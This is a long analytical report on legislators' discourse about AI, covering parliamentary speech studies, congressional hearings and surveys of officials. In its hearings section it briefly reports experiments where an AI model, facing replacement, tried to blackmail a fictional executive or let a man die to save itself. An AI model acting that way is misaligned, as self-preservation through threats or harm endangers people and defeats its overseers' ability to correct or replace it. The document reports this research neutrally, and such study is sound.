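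Most of the responses members proposed would increase the use of AI. Enablement and investment, which includes public money for infrastructure and help for firms that adopt AI, made up 55.2 percent of responses mentioned. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 percent, and training 20.6 percent. Compensation, such as income support or shorter working hours, made up 2.3 percent, or about 125 mentions in more than three years. Members were arguing about how fast to adopt the technology before anyone knew how many jobs it would destroy, whereas earlier researchers on automation had mostly expected politicians to argue about compensation once workers had been harmed.

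Party families raised the subject about equally often but described it very differently. The shares below cover only speeches with a clear diagnosis and can total more than 100 percent because one speech may mention both a threat and an opportunity.

| Party family | Diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90%, opportunity in fewer than a third | Mainly regulation and restriction |
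| Green | Leans toward threat | Evenly split between regulation and enablement |
| Social democratic | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement ahead of regulation |
| Christian democratic, liberal, conservative | Opportunity in roughly 80–86%, threat in about a third | Mainly enablement |
| Radical right | Close to the mainstream right, with threat slightly more common | Mainly enablement |

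The social democrats' middle position comes from two groups of speeches. Those that described a threat usually called for regulation, and those that described an opportunity overwhelmingly called for enablement.

Chueri and Törnberg also grouped summaries of the speeches by similarity of meaning. Under the broad label "regulation and restriction", the largest group, at 36.1 percent, was about protecting copyright, the creative industries and the media. Rules on management by algorithm, platform work and human oversight made up only 13.0 percent. Talk of threats was more uniform, with 53.1 percent of it about lost jobs and income.

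Members of governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition members to describe AI as an opportunity and to support policies that enable it, while opposition members tended to describe it as a threat and support regulation. The difference remained after controlling for party family, country and year, but it was smaller than the differences between party families. Governments have to answer for economic growth and buy AI for public services, so they have reasons to sound confident. The comparison doesn't show that taking office changes what a party says. A better test would follow the same parties as they moved in and out of government.

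The study measures speeches rather than legislation. It covers only countries whose records the researchers could recover, so its sample is not random, and it ends in April 2026. Its main limitation is that it does not show whether parties divide in the same way over the other dangers of AI.

### Ideology and its rivals

Chueri and Törnberg conclude that parties are fitting AI into their existing political vocabularies. If that is right, Green politicians in Finland and New Zealand could sound alike on AI without having met or shared an adviser. Their common view about employers and technology would have spread long before they applied it to AI.

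The evidence for this is strongest on the radical right, whose parties talked about AI mainly as an opportunity, in terms close to those of conservatives. Earlier studies had found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to support these parties. If parties simply voiced their voters' economic fears, the radical right should therefore have warned about AI more than the mainstream right did. Chueri and Törnberg think that national strength and the fear of falling behind were more familiar themes for radical-right parties than protection at work.

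However, the table could look much the same if members were briefed by the same groups. Left-wing parties tend to listen to trade unions and right-wing parties to employers, and both unions and employers organize across borders. The corpus does not record whom members met, and Chueri and Törnberg name the influence of unions, employers and technology firms as a subject for later research. The two explanations can also work together, because a party's ideology helps determine which groups it listens to.

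Parties might also copy sister parties abroad, in which case one country's party would adopt a frame first and the others would adopt it later. The published model cannot detect this, because it assumes that the use of a frame changes from year to year in the same way for every party family. It therefore cannot show whether a gap between greens and conservatives existed from the start or opened gradually.

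National circumstances also explain some of what members say. Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were among the countries where speakers leaned toward presenting AI as a threat, while those in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany leaned strongly toward presenting it as an opportunity. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared debates on AI in general, rather than only on AI and work, from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland. American speakers emphasized defense, Singaporeans economic innovation and the workforce, and members of the European Parliament ethical governance. Swiss members said little about AI and mostly discussed its regulation. Ideology may therefore explain differences between parties in one chamber better than differences between chambers.

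Left and right have argued about work for more than a century, so party differences over it were always likely. A newer topic may not divide them so quickly. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied US state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, partly through four debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that the parties cooperated broadly at first, in part because sponsors placed their bills in policy areas where the parties were not already fighting. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to issues already associated with one party.

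The pattern across 33 parliaments is good evidence that party beliefs shape how legislators talk about AI and jobs, but weak evidence about loss of control or extinction, on which no party family already had a position. Individual legislators depart from their party family's average even on jobs, as Hawley did when he warned that AI was replacing American workers.

### Counting mentions

A much simpler measure is how often legislatures mention AI at all. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI has counted these mentions in its annual AI Index. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), mentions across 75 countries and territories rose 21.3 percent, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, and had grown more than ninefold since 2016. The policy chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks witnesses at US congressional hearings instead of mentions,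 so 2024 is still the latest year in the series.

Interest in AI was rising in Congress well before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) counts more than three times as many mentions of AI in the congressional record for the 116th Congress (2019–20) as for the previous Congress. The 2025 edition also counts mentions in congressional committee reports, which reached 136 in the 118th Congress (2023–24), up 83.8 percent from the previous Congress. The two counts cover different documents, so they cannot be combined into a single trend.

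A "mention" in the worldwide count is a legislative session whose record contains the phrase "artificial intelligence." A full day's debate on AI and a single passing remark each count as one mention. Parliaments that sit more often can accumulate more mentions. Spain had 314 of the 1,889 mentions in 2024, about a sixth, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123.

The number of times members mention AI does not measure what they think of it. Spain had the most mentions, and its members tended to describe AI as a threat when they discussed AI and work. Taiwan's parliament devoted an unusually large share of its speeches to AI and work, and its members strongly tended to describe AI as an opportunity.

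A count also cannot show who influenced whom, since shared evidence, shared briefers and copying would all raise it. The timing of an increase helps somewhat. Suter and colleagues found a steep increase in all four of their legislatures after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, driven mostly by concerns about ethics and regulation. Because the four legislatures are so far apart and changed together, the release is a more likely explanation than views spreading from one to the next.

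Legislators can talk more about AI without changing what they say about it. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied narratives about AI in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release and the passage of the EU's AI Act. The narratives barely changed, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by their institute, CAIS. Throughout the period, the documents expressed confidence that governments could control AI effectively and called for coordinated rules. If ChatGPT led members of the European Parliament to speak about AI more often, many of them seem to have kept the same narrative.

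### Who spoke first

**Lead-lag analysis** tests whether one group's past statements help to predict another group's later ones. To find out whether the public leads Congress, for example, a researcher can try to predict this week's congressional messages about AI from those of the previous two weeks, and then see whether adding the public's earlier messages improves the prediction:

Cₜ = a + b₁Cₜ₋₁ + b₂Cₜ₋₂ + c₁Pₜ₋₁ + c₂Pₜ₋₂ + error

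Cₜ is the number of congressional messages in week t, and P is the number from the public. If c₁ and c₂ are reliably above zero, public messages tend to increase before congressional messages do. Swapping the two variables in the equation shows whether Congress also leads the public.

The closest thing to such a test for AI is Schiff (2024), *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, which covers 2017 to 2019. Schiff collected about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, then used keyword lists to sort them into frames of innovation, ethics, and competition with other countries. Keywords are cruder than a model that reads whole speeches, because they can put a tweet that dismisses ethical worries in the same frame as one that shares them.

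Schiff first compared activity within the same week. When public tweeting about AI was one standard deviation higher (a typical fluctuation), members of Congress posted about 22 percent more AI tweets than usual. When congressional tweeting was one standard deviation higher, the public posted about 2 percent more. Neither figure shows which group tweeted first, since both groups' tweets come from the same week. A second analysis used the two previous weeks, as in the equation above, and added the newspaper as a third source. Public attention explained 9 to 10 percent of the variation in congressional attention, and Congress had no comparable effect on the public.

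The public led members of Congress on AI in general and on the innovation frame, but not reliably on ethics or competition, the two frames that grew fastest in Congress. Between 2017 and 2019, ethics rose from almost none of the members' AI tweets to about half, and competition from almost none to about a quarter. Members must have taken up these two frames for some reason other than the public's lead. Schiff suggests that they may have relied on experts for military and geopolitical questions. That would fit an account in which briefers spread these views, but the data don't identify the experts.

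"The public" in this study means people who used the hashtag, a group Schiff notes was unusual. Some were probably researchers or technology workers, so part of the public's influence may have come from insiders. Schiff also warns that an outside event could have influenced both sides, and interprets the results more as a sign of shared attention than as proof of causation.

Schiff treats Congress as a single participant, which is the main limitation for studying how views spread among officials. Nobody appears to have published a study of which legislators first used particular phrases about AI and which colleagues followed. Such a study would need a phrase distinctive enough to trace, such as an odd statistic or a repeated mistake, and dated records of everything members say, including interviews, newsletters and committee hearings as well as floor speeches. In many parliaments, party leaders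 and committee chairs speak early in a debate by custom, so the order of floor speeches partly reflects that custom.

The study would then have to rule out sources that several members share. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI regulation, describes a 2023 House of Commons debate on a data protection bill in which the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited an open letter about AI and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. If another MP had made the same argument a week later, Collins would have appeared to lead, even if the second MP had read the letter and never heard him.

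Many members would also appear to lead others by chance. The US Congress has 535 voting members, so there are 285,690 possible pairings of a leader with a follower. If a researcher tested every pairing at the 5 percent significance level, about 14,000 would pass even if no member had ever influenced another. Naming the suspected leaders in advance, such as the chairs of particular committees, would avoid most of these false results.

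Finally, members usually speak about AI too rarely for their speeches to show who followed whom. The 5,317 speeches in the 33-parliament corpus, spread over its 936 national parties and 40 months, average about one speech per party every seven months. A sudden alarm such as that of September 2026 produces many more statements, but they come too close together to show this either.

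## Hearings: who is invited and what they are asked

A hearing transcript records what experts and members said, in order, so it is one of the few public records in which a reader can see officials take up, alter or ignore what outsiders tell them. Floor speeches seldom show what a member had just heard.

### How a hearing works

In the US Congress, the majority party in each chamber chairs its committees. The chair picks the subject, the title and most of the witnesses, and the minority party usually invites one or two more. These choices shape much of the hearing before anyone speaks. In *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, promised a hearing that would help "unleash American dominance in machine learning and next-generation computing." All four witnesses were company executives.

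At a hearing, the chair and the senior minority member make opening statements, each witness speaks for a few minutes, and members then take turns asking questions, usually for five minutes each. On June 25, 2025, 14 members of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) questioned three witnesses. The session, including opening statements, took 100 minutes, according to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Representative Jill Tokuda got to the subject of superintelligence only at the end of her turn, ran out of time, and asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

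Staff do much of the preparation. At the June hearing Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, displayed a prompt in which his staff had asked two chatbots for a blog post promoting eating disorders. Claude, made by Anthropic, refused, and the Chinese model DeepSeek complied. Krishnamoorthi then asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whether Claude could guess what someone had left out of a diary. He already knew the answer, because Clark had told him at an earlier meeting about trying it. A question that seems to ask for information may therefore put on record something the member learned in private, and readers of the transcript will know this only if the member mentions it.

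Members' offices then reuse the exchanges. After the May 2025 hearing, *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (Office of Sen. Lisa Blunt Rochester, 2025) publicized the Democrat's questions, and *Senator emphasizes Utah as a destination for AI infrastructure* (Office of Sen. John Curtis) published the Republican's exchange to promote Utah. Published versions of an exchange can differ. In Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), published on the website Tech Policy Press, Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether "we need NIST to set standards," referring to the federal standards agency. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) used bracketed words to change this to needing NIST "to support development of" standards. Altman answered that this was not needed but could be helpful, which sounds more dismissive after the milder question.

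Committees also invite the same people repeatedly. A representative of the R Street Institute, a think tank, testified at three House hearings on AI between April and June 2025 and recommended curbing state AI laws at two of them. The later of those two was before a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose leaders did not need persuading because the committee had already put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into its budget proposal. Haas observed that officials sometimes want experts to support a decision they have already made.

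### The "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Altman proposed an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could "take that license away," according to a summary by the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. The subcommittee held five more hearings under the title "Oversight of AI" by the end of 2024.

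In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, to see how the technology industry influenced senators' understanding of AI. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of testimony, each about three lines long, into themes.

Industry was the largest group among the 21 participants on any count, but whether it was a majority depends on how one classifies people like the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had publicly called for a pause in AI development. Eight participants were serving company executives, including Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Microsoft's Brad Smith. Leach classed another three, including Bengio, as belonging partly to industry, and two had formerly worked in it. The other eight were four academics, three heads of media companies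 or trade groups, and New Hampshire's secretary of state. The full list therefore supports a more modest claim than Leach's description of the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, which in one place is accompanied by a count of ten industry representatives among sixteen.

Leach found three assumptions that industry witnesses and senators shared:

- AI will bring enormous benefits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.
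- Nobody can stop AI's development. Blumenthal compared it to a gold rush and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."
- American companies' AI advances American values, and heavy regulation would be foreign to them. Leach calls this "AI nationalism."

The best evidence that senators absorbed the first assumption from a witness is a claim about cancer. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI might one day help cure it, but that current systems could not. At the second, Blumenthal listed "curing cancer" among AI's "enormously productive uses," without Altman's qualification. Leach noticed that several senators repeated witnesses' hopes as established facts.

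Other examples are weaker because the senators spoke before some of the witnesses they appear to echo. Leach quotes William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then says that Senator Cory Booker invoked the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third. Leach also describes senators taking up the link between AI and American values after industry representatives had laid it out, and quotes Senator Chris Coons on the Chinese system. Coons spoke at the first hearing too, before two of the four industry witnesses whom Leach quotes on this theme had testified.

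Leach's quotations show clearly that senators and executives talked alike. But thematic reading can show who influenced whom only if one group used the language first and the other is unlikely to have picked it up elsewhere. Americans had spoken of technology as progress long before 2023, and Leach cites work that found utopian descriptions of the internet "echoing in the halls of congress" by the end of the 1990s, so senators may have brought these ideas to the hearings. Leach also looked for industry-dominated ways of describing AI, and did not compare how often senators accepted a witness's claim with how often they challenged it.

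### What the parties ask about

Chamber of Progress' *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023) covers more hearings in less depth. Chamber of Progress is a self-described center-left technology industry group with corporate partners. It used an AI topic model to sort what lawmakers said at 28 hearings that year. Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were more likely to raise discrimination, misinformation and labor.

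The group also found that Congress changed its focus over the year. Early on, members played deepfake audio and discussed a new federal agency for AI, but by December they were examining specific harms and how existing regulators might handle them. The group's corporate partners had an interest in this shift, since a new agency would probably have regulated some of them. The shift need not mean that members had changed their minds, because chairs decide what hearings are about and members will discuss particular harms when those are the scheduled topic.

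Questions also serve party purposes, on AI as on other subjects. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, compiled a dataset of 16,130 hearings from the 108th to the 117th Congress (2003 to January 2023). They removed speakers' names and trained a language model to guess a questioner's party from the question alone. It was right 59 percent of the time, against 51.7 percent for always guessing the more common party. The researchers had to remove the names because the model was right 92 percent of the time with them left in.

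Questions therefore differ slightly but detectably by party. Rudra and colleagues think the difference is largest in high-profile committees such as House Oversight, where the model was 72 percent accurate. But Republicans asked 70 percent of the questions in that sample, so guessing "Republican" every time would have been almost as accurate. The model's largest improvement over guessing was nearly 11 percentage points, in the Veterans' Affairs committees, which the researchers describe as bipartisan. In the Senate Commerce Committee it improved by less than half a point. These improvements are hard to compare, because a model has less room to improve where one party asks most of the questions.

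The classifier cannot separate party messaging from sincere differences in what the parties care about, but a reader often can from the wording of individual questions. At the May 2025 hearing, Cruz asked how harmful it would be "to winning the race for AI" if America copied Europe's "heavy-handed" approval process. Nobody could answer "not at all" without disputing the question. Krishnamoorthi asked Clark to confirm that in an experiment an AI had let a man die to save itself. When Clark began to explain that researchers had built an extreme scenario to test the model, Krishnamoorthi cut in with "So the answer is yes." Senator Brian Schatz gave two executives 15 seconds each "for some cheerleading" about AI in public services. Such questions show what a member wants on the record, but they are weak evidence of what the member believes, because a member with private doubts could ask the same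 thing.

Hearing datasets have practical weaknesses too. Official transcripts appear between two months and two years after a hearing. Rudra and colleagues collected the transcripts for C-QUERI in April 2022, so it includes no hearings on ChatGPT or its successors. A similar collection, CoCoHD, runs through the 118th Congress (2023–24), but its developers built it to study how hearings affect financial markets. POPVOX's *Winning the AI Race*, an entry in a database of Senate witnesses, lists a total of four witnesses for the May 2025 hearing but names only three. The official transcript of the June hearing attributes a reply that plainly came from a witness to the congressman who had asked the question. Such errors can make it harder to establish whether a phrase began with a witness or a member.

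### Three sessions compared

Republicans chaired the three sessions below, and each chair chose a title about American strength.

| Session | Title | Guests | Who raised loss of control or human destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce Committee, May 8, 2025 | "Winning the AI Race" | Executives of OpenAI, the chipmaker AMD, the data center company CoreWeave, and Microsoft | Almost nobody |
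| House China committee, June 25, 2025 | "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead" | The heads of a defense think tank and of government affairs at an AI advocacy group, and Anthropic's head of policy | The senior Democrat, then two witnesses, then members of both parties |
| House Oversight roundtable, April 16, 2026 | "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" | Two policy advocates, a manufacturers' lobbyist, two industrial executives, a university's AI chief and a law professor | Members, after news about an Anthropic model |

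At the May 2025 hearing, Cruz opened by saying that America had to beat China and should not adopt the "command and control policies of Europe." The witnesses then repeated his themes. Altman called Cruz's remarks inspiring, set aside his prepared statement to tell a story about growing up with the internet, and added, "I don't want to live in Europe either." Smith drew part of his list of needs from what Cruz and Cantwell had just said. Someone who counted shared phrases without checking who used them first might credit the executives with the chairman's framing.

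Altman's position had also changed since 2023. When Cruz asked about requiring government approval before companies release AI models, Altman replied that it would be "disastrous." Lima-Strong described a notable shift by some industry leaders, and Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described an audience of "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers." Altman told Schatz that he increasingly feared regulation could go too far. That fear and the friendly audience may both explain the change. When a witness adjusts to the views of a committee's majority, their agreement will look like the result of persuasion.

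Senators adopted some of the witnesses' words. Senator Tim Sheehy asked each executive to say in five words what the industry needed, then repeated their answers: "infrastructure, electricians, universities, regulatory framework." Schatz, arguing for some regulation, pointed out that "guardrails" was Altman's own word. Smith had defined the race as a contest to supply the 78 percent of the world's people who live outside China and the United States. Senator Andy Kim was more careful about adopting this definition and asked Altman whether it was the right way to see the race.

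thezvi, a critic of the hearing, found almost no mention of catastrophic risk and none of extinction. The nearest thing in the first round of questions was Sheehy's joke that knowing the four executives were "behind the wheel" eased his worries about the Terminator films.

At a June 2025 hearing of the House China committee, the chairman, John Moolenaar, called AI "the space race of the 21st century" and the center of a new cold war. Before any witness spoke, Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*, which he described as a rogue AI army escaping human control, and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, then told the committee that there were two races: the familiar commercial and military contest with China, and a race toward superintelligence that he described as "humanity against time."

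Members often repeated what the witnesses said, and several changed it as they did so:

- Beall had warned of a possible crisis if "any Nation" developed superintelligence, especially a hostile one. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, attributed to him the view that losing the race could trigger a global crisis, and concluded, "We have got to win."
- Beall had called chip smuggling "perhaps one of the most critical national security issues of our time." Johnson turned this into "the most important national security challenge of our time" and applied it to AI as a whole.
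- Clark had said that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, because "we have to get safety right." Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, later reminded Clark of having said that "we need to win the race."
- Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, took up the term superintelligence but made it the prize in an arms race, which the first country to build it would win.

In each case the member used the witness's vocabulary to talk about the race with China, which is closer to picking out parts of the testimony than to copying it. The witnesses had also talked about that race, so members didn't have to invent the connection. Beall warned about losing control and promised a strategy for "American dominance" in the same statement.

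The hearing also shows how a legislator can credit a phrase to the wrong person. Torres compared the contest with China to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, and asked Clark whether the comparison was right. Clark said it was partly wrong, because private companies had created the technology. Later Zach Nunn, a Republican, said that AI was the Manhattan Project of this generation, "as this distinguished panel has highlighted." The panel had not said so in its spoken testimony. Nunn had probably heard the phrase from a Democratic colleague.

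Tokuda referred to a potential "loss of 10 to 20 percent of white-collar jobs" and credited the point to her colleague Shontel Brown, who had given no such figure. Tokuda seems to have mixed up Amodei's forecast for total unemployment with his forecast for entry-level white-collar jobs. If other officials repeated the garbled figure, researchers could probably trace it to Tokuda or to whoever briefed her.

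Members of both parties worried about AI systems themselves, but much of that worry came from one company, Anthropic. Clark described an experiment in which Claude, facing replacement, tried to blackmail a fictional executive. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about the same finding, which he had seen in Clark's newsletter. Krishnamoorthi asked about a related Anthropic experiment. Clark said that models from every major company behaved similarly in tests, which is some corroboration, although the committee heard this only from Anthropic. Clark told Dunn not to worry, because American companies did this research openly, but Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

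Wildeford called this session the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history." In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi quoted that judgment but complained that most of the session was still about beating China. Ashley Hinson, a Republican, was suspicious of Anthropic and asked Clark about conflicts of interest because senior employees had worked for the Biden administration. Members' trust in the warnings probably depended on what they thought of whoever gave them.

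Two legislators drew opposite conclusions from the same figure in the May and June hearings. In May, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, complained that 90 percent of the previous year's new power generation had been wind and solar, and asked whether that made America less competitive. In June, Torres told Clark that 90 percent of new capacity came from clean energy, and argued that cutting its tax credits would hurt America in the race. Both accepted the witnesses' claim that the race required far more electricity, and each used it to defend his party's existing energy policy.

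At an April 2026 roundtable, a less formal event than a hearing, Eric Burlison invited members to "chime in at any time," according to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026). Burlison, a Republican, chaired one of the two House Oversight subcommittees involved. A week earlier, his office had announced a discussion of "American dominance" and named six guests in *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026). By the day of the roundtable there was a seventh guest, Spencer Overton, a law professor who had served in the Obama administration.

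The guests mostly talked about growth and competition. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, told members that raising productivity growth by one percentage point a year would make the economy 22 percent larger by 2045, according to ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026). None of the guests represented a company that builds leading AI models.

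Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction." Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, doubted that Congress would act and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire." Many members worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had announced but restricted to selected customers because of its apparent ability to defeat cybersecurity. These details come from *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news report that Min's office reposted and Newsday also carried. Reporters select striking remarks, so the session may have been calmer than the account suggests.

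Atkinson answered Crane's question, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he still wanted the government to pay for more safety research. Beall, who had warned the China committee about superintelligence ten months earlier, told members this time that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security. The report attributes the sharpest fears to the members, who may have heard them from colleagues or in earlier meetings. But the news about Mythos, which had reached members of both parties, came from a company that was not present.

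## Surveys of legislators and local officials

Members of Congress know that colleagues, reporters and voters can read the questions they ask at hearings. Their answers to a confidential survey should be closer to what they believe, but it is hard to get officials to respond. *Regulating AI* (2026) says that little is known about what policymakers weigh when they write AI laws. It draws on reports by state committees instead of a survey, which avoids the problem of non-response, but these reports are also public positions.

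### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence on views before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 comes from officials who run American counties, towns and townships. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys elected officials, questioned random samples of them in May and June of 2022 and 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) analyzes 524 complete responses from the first wave and 504 from the second. All the officials served places with more than 1,000 residents, and about 57 percent were Republicans.

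The officials judged how AI would affect 17 things between 2025 and 2050, using five-point scales such as "strongly decrease" to "strongly increase." To keep the survey short, the researchers gave each official a random selection of the questions. Each official saw only five of the 15 policy proposals, so each policy figure is based on about 340 people's answers. The shares below combine both waves.

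| Expected effect of AI, 2025–2050 | Share of local officials |
|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
| Less data privacy and security | 64% |
| More innovation in the US | 62% |
| More political polarization | 59% |
| Higher chance of a war between great powers | 56% |
| Weaker US democracy | 53% |
| Better local transportation and infrastructure | 51% |
| Fewer local jobs | 48% |

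Local officials gave these answers in 2022 and 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since. The list also has no question about human extinction or loss of control, so it doesn't show how many officials already worried about either.

Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects but disagreed about what to do. Republicans were less favorable to regulation in general and to nearly every policy on the list, including taxes on companies' use of robots, bias audits for hiring software, and rules to make AI systems safe and fair. Chueri and Törnberg made the same distinction between diagnosis and remedy when they coded parliamentary speeches, but the parties in those speeches disagreed about both.

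Agreement with the statement "AI should be regulated by the government" changed the most between the waves, rising from 56 to 74 percent. Two samples of about 500 people can differ by five or six points through chance, but not plausibly by 18. A change in party balance can't explain the rise either, because the second sample had slightly more Republicans, who were less likely to agree. Support rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, and Democrats had less room to rise, so the results don't establish that ChatGPT changed Republicans' views more than Democrats'.

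Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's long-run effects. In 2022, 37 percent thought AI's overall effect on the country until 2100 would be positive and 35 percent thought it would be negative. By 2023, 22 percent expected a positive effect and 55 percent a negative one. Hatz and colleagues asked a random half of the officials to think about local children who might still be alive in 2100 before answering, but this made no reliable difference to their answers.

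The main analysis found no significant change between the waves on the 17 specific effects. That result depends partly on the researchers' decision to count "I don't know", which up to a quarter of officials chose on some questions, as a neutral answer. When they instead treated it as missing and estimated what those officials would have said, average expectations of national harms rose by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, and expectations of national benefits fell by about as much. The officials probably did become somewhat more worried about particular harms, but their support for regulation grew much more.

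ChatGPT is an obvious explanation for the shift, and it fits the theory of shared evidence, since thousands of local officials saw the same product at about the same time. But they also saw the same news coverage, and Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in the month the second wave began. Two survey waves can't separate these influences. Despite the officials' support for regulation, more than half said they would not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI in their own jobs, and 57 percent thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

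### State legislators

In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators an invitation to a short online survey. It followed an email experiment that two of the three researchers had run on legislators. Staff could answer for a member. By early 2022, 129 offices in 44 states had answered, a response rate of just under 2 percent. No office replied from California or Texas, two of the most populous states.

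The parties agreed on a good deal. Asked to choose between two statements, 65 percent of respondents said the risks of waiting to regulate were too large and the rest said it was too soon to regulate, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties agreed less on questions about police, soldiers and the power of government.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
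| Would support data privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labor | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Governments need to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |

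These percentages come from roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties is unlikely to be due to chance only if it reaches about 18 points. The gaps on policing, weapons and formal regulation are that large. The apparent agreement on privacy and ethics is less certain, because a real gap of ten points could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

Question wording also matters. Ninety-six percent of respondents supported the careful management of AI, a position that is hard to oppose. The near-agreement on starting to regulate came from a forced choice between two statements. A few months later, a survey of local officials offered a neutral midpoint on whether government should regulate AI, and only 43 percent of Republicans agreed that it should. The two surveys questioned different people, but the difference in question format probably explains some of the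 contrast.

The survey also asked whom policymakers should listen to about AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, and Democrats gave more weight to the federal government, international bodies and academics. On ethical and social questions, though, both parties ranked academics second on average. If legislators act on these preferences, company briefings will reach mostly Republicans, while briefings by academics may reach both parties.

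### How far a 2 percent response rate can mislead

**Nonresponse bias** is the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from people who don't. For any percentage, it equals:

error = share who did not answer × (respondents' figure − nonrespondents' figure)

When 98 percent of the people surveyed do not answer, the result is off by nearly the whole difference between those who answer and those who don't. Mailing the survey to more people doesn't reduce this error if people keep answering at the same rates.

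Suppose one state legislator in ten takes a strong interest in AI, and 90 percent of these want to start regulating it, compared with 40 percent of the others. Then 45 percent of all legislators want to start regulating AI. If 9 percent of the interested legislators and 1 percent of the others answer the survey email, about 66 from each group reply out of 7,355 legislators. That is a response rate of 1.8 percent, about what Jacobson and colleagues got. Interested legislators are a tenth of the total but half of the respondents, so 65 percent of respondents want to start regulating. This matches the figure in the real survey, but in this example it is 20 points above the true figure for all legislators.

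The size of the error depends on how much more often the interested legislators answer:

| Interested legislators answer | Their share of replies | Reported support | True support |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as others | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 3 times as often | 25% | 52.5% | 45% |
| 9 times as often | 50% | 65% | 45% |
| 20 times as often | 69% | 74% | 45% |

All of these inputs are invented, and the real survey may be accurate. If offices answered because a staff member had time, and having time is unrelated to views on AI, then even a 2 percent response rate produces no bias. Nobody can tell from the replies whether this was the case. Jacobson and colleagues compared their respondents with all state legislators and found them similar in sex, length of service and chamber, but none of these traits measures interest in AI.

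Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of legislators. Weighting the parties correctly would raise overall support for formal regulation from about 47 to 51 percent. The gap between the parties is harder to correct, because Republicans who answer a survey on AI policy may be more open to regulation than most Republicans, which would make the parties look closer than they are.

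The survey of local officials has a milder form of the problem. Respondents tended to come from larger, better-educated and more Democratic places than local officials in general. Hatz and colleagues weighted their statistical models to correct for some of this, but the percentages they report are unweighted. If the bias was the same in both years, it would mostly cancel out in a comparison between them. But it may have changed, because different kinds of officials may have been interested enough to respond after ChatGPT's release.

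### How state AI bills became partisan

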